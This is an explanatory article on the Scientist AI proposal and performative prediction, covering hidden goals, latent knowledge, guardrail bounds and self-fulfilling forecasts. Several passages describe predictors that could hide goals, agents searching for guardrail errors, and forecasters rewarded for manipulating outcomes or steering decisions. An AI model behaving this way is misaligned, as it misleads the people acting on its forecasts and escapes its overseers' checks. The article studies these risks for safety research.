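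A predictor that only returns probabilities provides data for only the first of the three penalties. It can be perfectly coherent without a utility function. The axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 are stronger, because they apply to preferences between actions. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Andrews warns that both the distribution and the utility function could still be terrible.

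Researchers also disagree about whether coherence arguments show that advanced AI systems will have goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that capable agents will tend to look like maximisers of expected utility, because agents that don't maximise it waste resources, for example by paying to trade in a circle. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that ranks exactly those twitches highest. Coherence in this sense therefore does not imply that a system will seek power or resources.

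In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step in Yudkowsky's argument, objecting that the theorems usually cited assume an agent can rank every pair of options. An agent without a complete ranking can avoid wasteful trades by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it already turned down.

Shah's reply also shows why this distinction cannot establish that Scientist AI has no goals. One can describe a predictor as maximising its expected score, and a system with harmful goals can have perfectly coherent beliefs. A system doesn't need preferences to be trained for coherent probabilities, but the training won't remove any preferences it has. The argument that Scientist AI has no hidden goals has to rest on consequence invariance and the safety bound.

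### Hidden goals and hidden beliefs

A training process without goals could still produce a network that has them. The LessWrong discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, about predictors in general, includes the argument that the best predictor is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses actions for their outcomes. A commenter replies that this imagines an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to predict, whereas developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from it.

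Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to make coordinated errors, which the loss would penalise. But the penalty could be very small. If the errors affected one training question in a million and each added at most 1 to the loss on its question, they would raise the average loss by at most a millionth. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to have a minimum total weight in training, but the few that matter for a particular plan could be a tiny fraction of the safety questions.

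The Predictor might also have knowledge that it does not report. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a system to report its beliefs honestly "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI addresses this problem by expressing latent statements in ordinary language, so that people can ask about them directly. But the meaning of a latent statement could change during training. "The mayor took a bribe" might come to mean "people in the town believe that the mayor took a bribe", which would explain many newspaper stories equally well. Bengio named this drift when an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest.

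Bengio and colleagues expect the statement to keep its meaning because it must also fit measurements, translations, and other statements that support or contradict it. This defence is weakest for claims with little evidence beyond what people say. Canavan and colleagues saw a similar confusion between factual accuracy and political leaning in existing models. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose comparing answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", and checking whether the answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

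They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words. They argue that the safety case does not require solving this problem completely, because a hidden belief would be dangerous only if it led to the coordinated errors that the bound covers.

### The prior

Even a perfect Predictor's answers depend on its prior. If the prior probability of a bribe drops from 0.2 to 0.05 and the other inputs stay the same, the posterior drops from 0.44 to about 0.14. Both answers are honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because they follow from the prior and the data without regard to the effects of the answer.

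They want a broad prior that favours simple causal models and gives every model in the class some probability. They also assume that the class contains a correct model and that nobody has selected the data to produce a harmful result. If the posterior came to favour a malicious agent as the explanation for the data, they expect that people could discover this by asking the Predictor for explanations, and that the guardrail's estimates of harm would rise. But if the prior gives an ordinary hazard too little probability, the guardrail will underestimate that probability too.

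### Cost and agents

Developers will compare Scientist AI with language models that already work. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that Scientist AI could reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models and need not cost more. Bengio and colleagues also argue that contextualization need not make a good Predictor less capable, because the Predictor could recover ordinary next-word predictions from its answers. They have not tested this. Their safety case covers only a Predictor that does not start from an existing language model. Starting from one would be cheaper, and they think such experiments could provide evidence for the approach.

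Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late, because the leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about 35 million dollars from philanthropists and would need billions to train a frontier model. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to help train and evaluate core components of the system. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still under construction. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even without a guarantee that this one will succeed.

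Many customers want agents that carry out tasks, not just a system that predicts. Bengio told Wiblin that one could build an agent by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal while meeting a safety goal. He believes modified training could give this agent similar guarantees, but the published bound covers only a single Predictor, not agents built on it.

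An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve would test it much harder than ordinary users do. If the guardrail wrongly approved one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that proposed 100,000 harmful actions would get about ten approved. Bengio acknowledges that designers will have to prevent agents from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes.

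## Safety argument: predictions that change what they predict

People act on published forecasts and can change whether those forecasts come true. This makes it harder for LawZero to train a predictor that has no preference about what happens.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes the event more likely. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the Federal Reserve predicting a recession, which leads companies to build fewer factories and makes a recession more likely. A forecast is self-defeating if announcing it makes the event less likely, as when an epidemic warning persuades people to stay at home.

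Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a predictor risks systematic errors if it ignores the effects of its forecasts, but if it accounts for them, it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Forecasts that remain right once people hear them

An announced probability q has to be right after people have reacted to it:

q = P(event, if the predictor announces q).

A value that satisfies this condition is called a fixed point. There may be one, several or none.

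Suppose drivers avoid a road when they hear that a traffic jam is likely, so that a forecast of q makes the probability of a jam 0.7 − 0.4q. A forecast of 0.7 would reduce the probability to 0.42, and only a forecast of 0.5 would equal the resulting probability.

Suppose engineers will repair a levee only if the forecast probability of failure is at least 0.5. The levee fails with probability 0.1 if they repair it and 0.8 if they don't. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so there is no solution. This happens because the probability of failure drops suddenly when the forecast reaches 0.5. If the probability of an event varies continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one solution.

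Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with several. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the probability of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5 (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
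| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |

The solutions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the newspaper replaces its forecast each day with the probability that the previous forecast produced. Starting from 0.5, it would announce 0.476 and then 0.446, and eventually settle at 0.1. Starting from 0.7, it would announce 0.718 and then 0.738, and eventually settle at 0.9. The solution at 0.6 is unstable, because a forecast slightly above or below it moves further away each day.

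Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both coherent if the predictor gives the remaining probability to "no run", so we can't use coherence to choose between them. Each would also be perfectly calibrated over many such banks, and both have the same expected Brier score, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But announcing 0.9 makes a run nine times as likely as announcing 0.1 does.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

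*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a way to remove this influence from the score of an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. Its "counterfactual oracle" has a small probability of having its answer hidden from everyone. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If people can read the answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens.

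The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read it, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, the fully trained network predicts 6, and once people read that forecast the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were kept hidden, but not on those that people read.

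This error can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out wrong because someone acted on them. If the engineers would do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would give the levee a 0.8 probability of failing, and on seeing it they would repair the levee. But a forecast that ignores its own effect on profits is less useful to an investor.

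The design works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can check, which excludes latent statements such as whether a mayor took a bribe. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

### The Predict-O-Matic

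In 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published "The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic", a story about a machine designed only to predict accurately. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists the problems in the story. The machine's answers shape events ("If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise"), and it pushes the world towards being more predictable.

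Predictions can change what they predict without anyone intending it. Suppose a man often asks a predictor what he will do next and tends to follow its answer. This makes him slightly more predictable, so the next answer fits him better, and his habits become more regular. Accuracy can also hide a bad forecast. A shop that stocks exactly as much milk as it expects to sell can have a perfect forecasting record while turning away half its customers, because it can't sell more than it stocks.

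Readers of the story disagreed about whether a system trained only to predict would search for self-fulfilling answers. Some argued that it would model itself like any other object and have no reason to look for them. Others replied that if its predictions affect the data used to train it, training will favour versions that find such answers, because they come true. One of these critics accepted that the problem would probably not arise if developers trained the system only on data it could not affect and then froze it. Scientist AI's training on a fixed dataset follows the same principle.

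### When repeated retraining settles

Many developers retrain their models on data that earlier versions have influenced. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gave the field its name. They call a model stable if refitting it to the data it has influenced leaves it unchanged.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

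ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model, γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1, which means that any change in the forecast must change the real probability by a smaller amount.

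The traffic forecast meets this condition because ε is 0.4, and retraining settles at 0.5. The bank forecast does not, because the slope of its curve reaches almost 1.25 between 0.5 and 0.6. Retraining the levee forecast never settles. A forecast of 0.1 leaves the levee unrepaired, so the next forecast is 0.8, which leads to a repair and another forecast of 0.1. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar case that alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

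The condition is easier to meet when only part of the data responds to the forecasts, as *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows. If forecasts had no influence on a quarter of the data about the bank, the steepest slope would fall to about 0.93, and retraining would settle on the same answer from any starting point.

A stable model need not have a low loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that retraining can converge to the model whose loss is highest when its effects on the data are included. Researchers studying performative prediction therefore often look for the model with the lowest such loss. But for a forecaster, this goal rewards changing the world to make it easier to predict.

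### How proper scores reward influence

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the forecast does not affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when this assumption fails, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

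The reason is visible in how the expected Brier score changes as the forecast q rises:

2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q).

The first term pulls the forecast towards the resulting probability f(q). The second comes from the forecast's influence on the event and depends on f′(q), the slope of the response curve. When announcing a higher probability makes the event more likely, this term pushes the forecast away from 0.5, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict.

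| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The predictor scores best by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement is inaccurate, and it makes a run more likely than any other announcement does. Under the log score, which heavily penalises false certainty, the best announcement is a probability of about 0.97. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they don't end in a self-fulfilling forecast.

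Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are response curves for which the best-scoring forecast is not honest, including curves with only one honest forecast. If the curve is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at the extremes. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probability is at most the steepest slope of the curve times the forecast's distance from 0.5. If the honest forecast is 0.6 and the slope is 0.2, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.633 and the resulting probability is about 0.607.

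They also showed that special scoring rules can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as desired. But these rules make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, and still favour either the highest or the lowest solution. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

When forecasts guide decisions, a forecaster can also have an incentive to steer the decision toward a more predictable outcome. Suppose a mayor will adopt whichever of two policies looks more likely to work. Policy A would work with probability 0.6 and policy B with probability 0.05. An honest forecaster gets A adopted and expects a Brier score of 0.24. If it instead gives A a probability of 0.01, the mayor adopts B and the expected score improves to 0.0475. Nobody tests the false forecast for A, because A is never adopted. Hudson shows in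 *Joint Scoring Rules* that zero-sum competition between forecasters can remove this incentive. If each forecaster's reward is its own score minus its rival's, a more predictable outcome improves both scores equally and leaves their rewards unchanged.

Another solution is to drop the influence term from training. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes a method that treats f(q) as a constant when adjusting the forecast, even though it depends on q. Training then settles only at honest forecasts, where f(q) = q. For the bank, these are 0.1 and 0.9, and the starting point determines which one the model reaches.

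### Scientist AI's approach

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to learn the whole response curve and the Scaffold to decide what to announce. They treat the announcement as an intervention, meaning an action imposed from outside, rather than as evidence. Someone who sees a forecast of 0.9 might infer that the predictor found problems in the bank's accounts. But a forecast imposed from outside doesn't depend on what the predictor found, so it gives no information about the accounts. It should change only beliefs about the future, such as how many customers will withdraw their money.

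The predictor estimates the probability of a run for each possible announcement. Training must not give it any feedback through the effects of an announcement, so it can learn that announcing 0.9 would lead to a run without being rewarded for preferring 0.9 to 0.1. The posterior gives one answer for each value of q, so the predictor's training target is unique and only the Scaffold has to choose between solutions.

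Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these counterfactuals accurately remains an open problem. For each event, the data show only what followed the announcement that was made, not what would have followed a different one. Past announcements also depended on circumstances, since forecasters mostly predict runs on banks that are already weak. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding those outcomes to the training data. It is unclear how well what a predictor learns from toy situations would carry over to a real banking panic.

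Small errors in the curve can have large effects. For announced probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the resulting probability is never more than about 0.022 above the announced one. If the predictor underestimated the whole curve by 0.03, it would therefore miss the two higher solutions and find only one, near 0.06. The Scaffold would then have no warning that a self-fulfilling panic was possible.

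### Choosing what to announce

Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit rules that people can audit. They allow, for example, a rule of preferring the solution with the lowest predicted risk of a specified harm. If that harm is a bank run, the Scaffold would announce 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the solution that commits least about the future. If this means the solution closest to 0.5, the Scaffold would announce 0.6, making a run six times as likely as under the first rule, even though the choice was made without regard to its consequences.

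If no value satisfies the condition, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the one that comes closest. For the levee, this is just under 0.5, which misses the resulting probability of 0.8 by a little over 0.3. Announcing exactly 0.5 would miss by 0.4, but the engineers would repair the levee. The guardrail might not prevent the worse choice of announcing just under 0.5, because it compares the risk of an announcement with the risk of staying silent, and both are 0.8 if the engineers do nothing when they hear no forecast.

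Moving the choice into code is still an improvement, because people can read, test and dispute a rule more easily than a preference hidden in a neural network. But whoever writes the rule is choosing between outcomes. Publishing the rule could also change the response curve, because a forecast of 0.1 may no longer reassure customers once they learn that the Scaffold always picks the most reassuring solution.

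Past forecasts can also influence later predictors, because a new training run may include records of events after an earlier predictor's release. Suppose the predictor announces 0.9 and the bank collapses. If the records include the announcement, the next predictor can attribute part of the collapse to panic. If they omit it, the bank will look weaker than it was, and similar banks may receive higher forecasts that cause more runs. Credit scores can create the same loop. A low score raises a borrower's interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the default then seems to confirm the score.

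No single training run rewards the predictor for causing the collapse, but a series of runs could still settle on one solution that nobody chose, as in the retraining loops that Perdomo and colleagues studied. Selection between runs could also reward influence, despite the ban on selecting predictors for their effects. A predictor whose forecasts cause the events they predict would have an excellent track record, which developers and customers will find hard to ignore.
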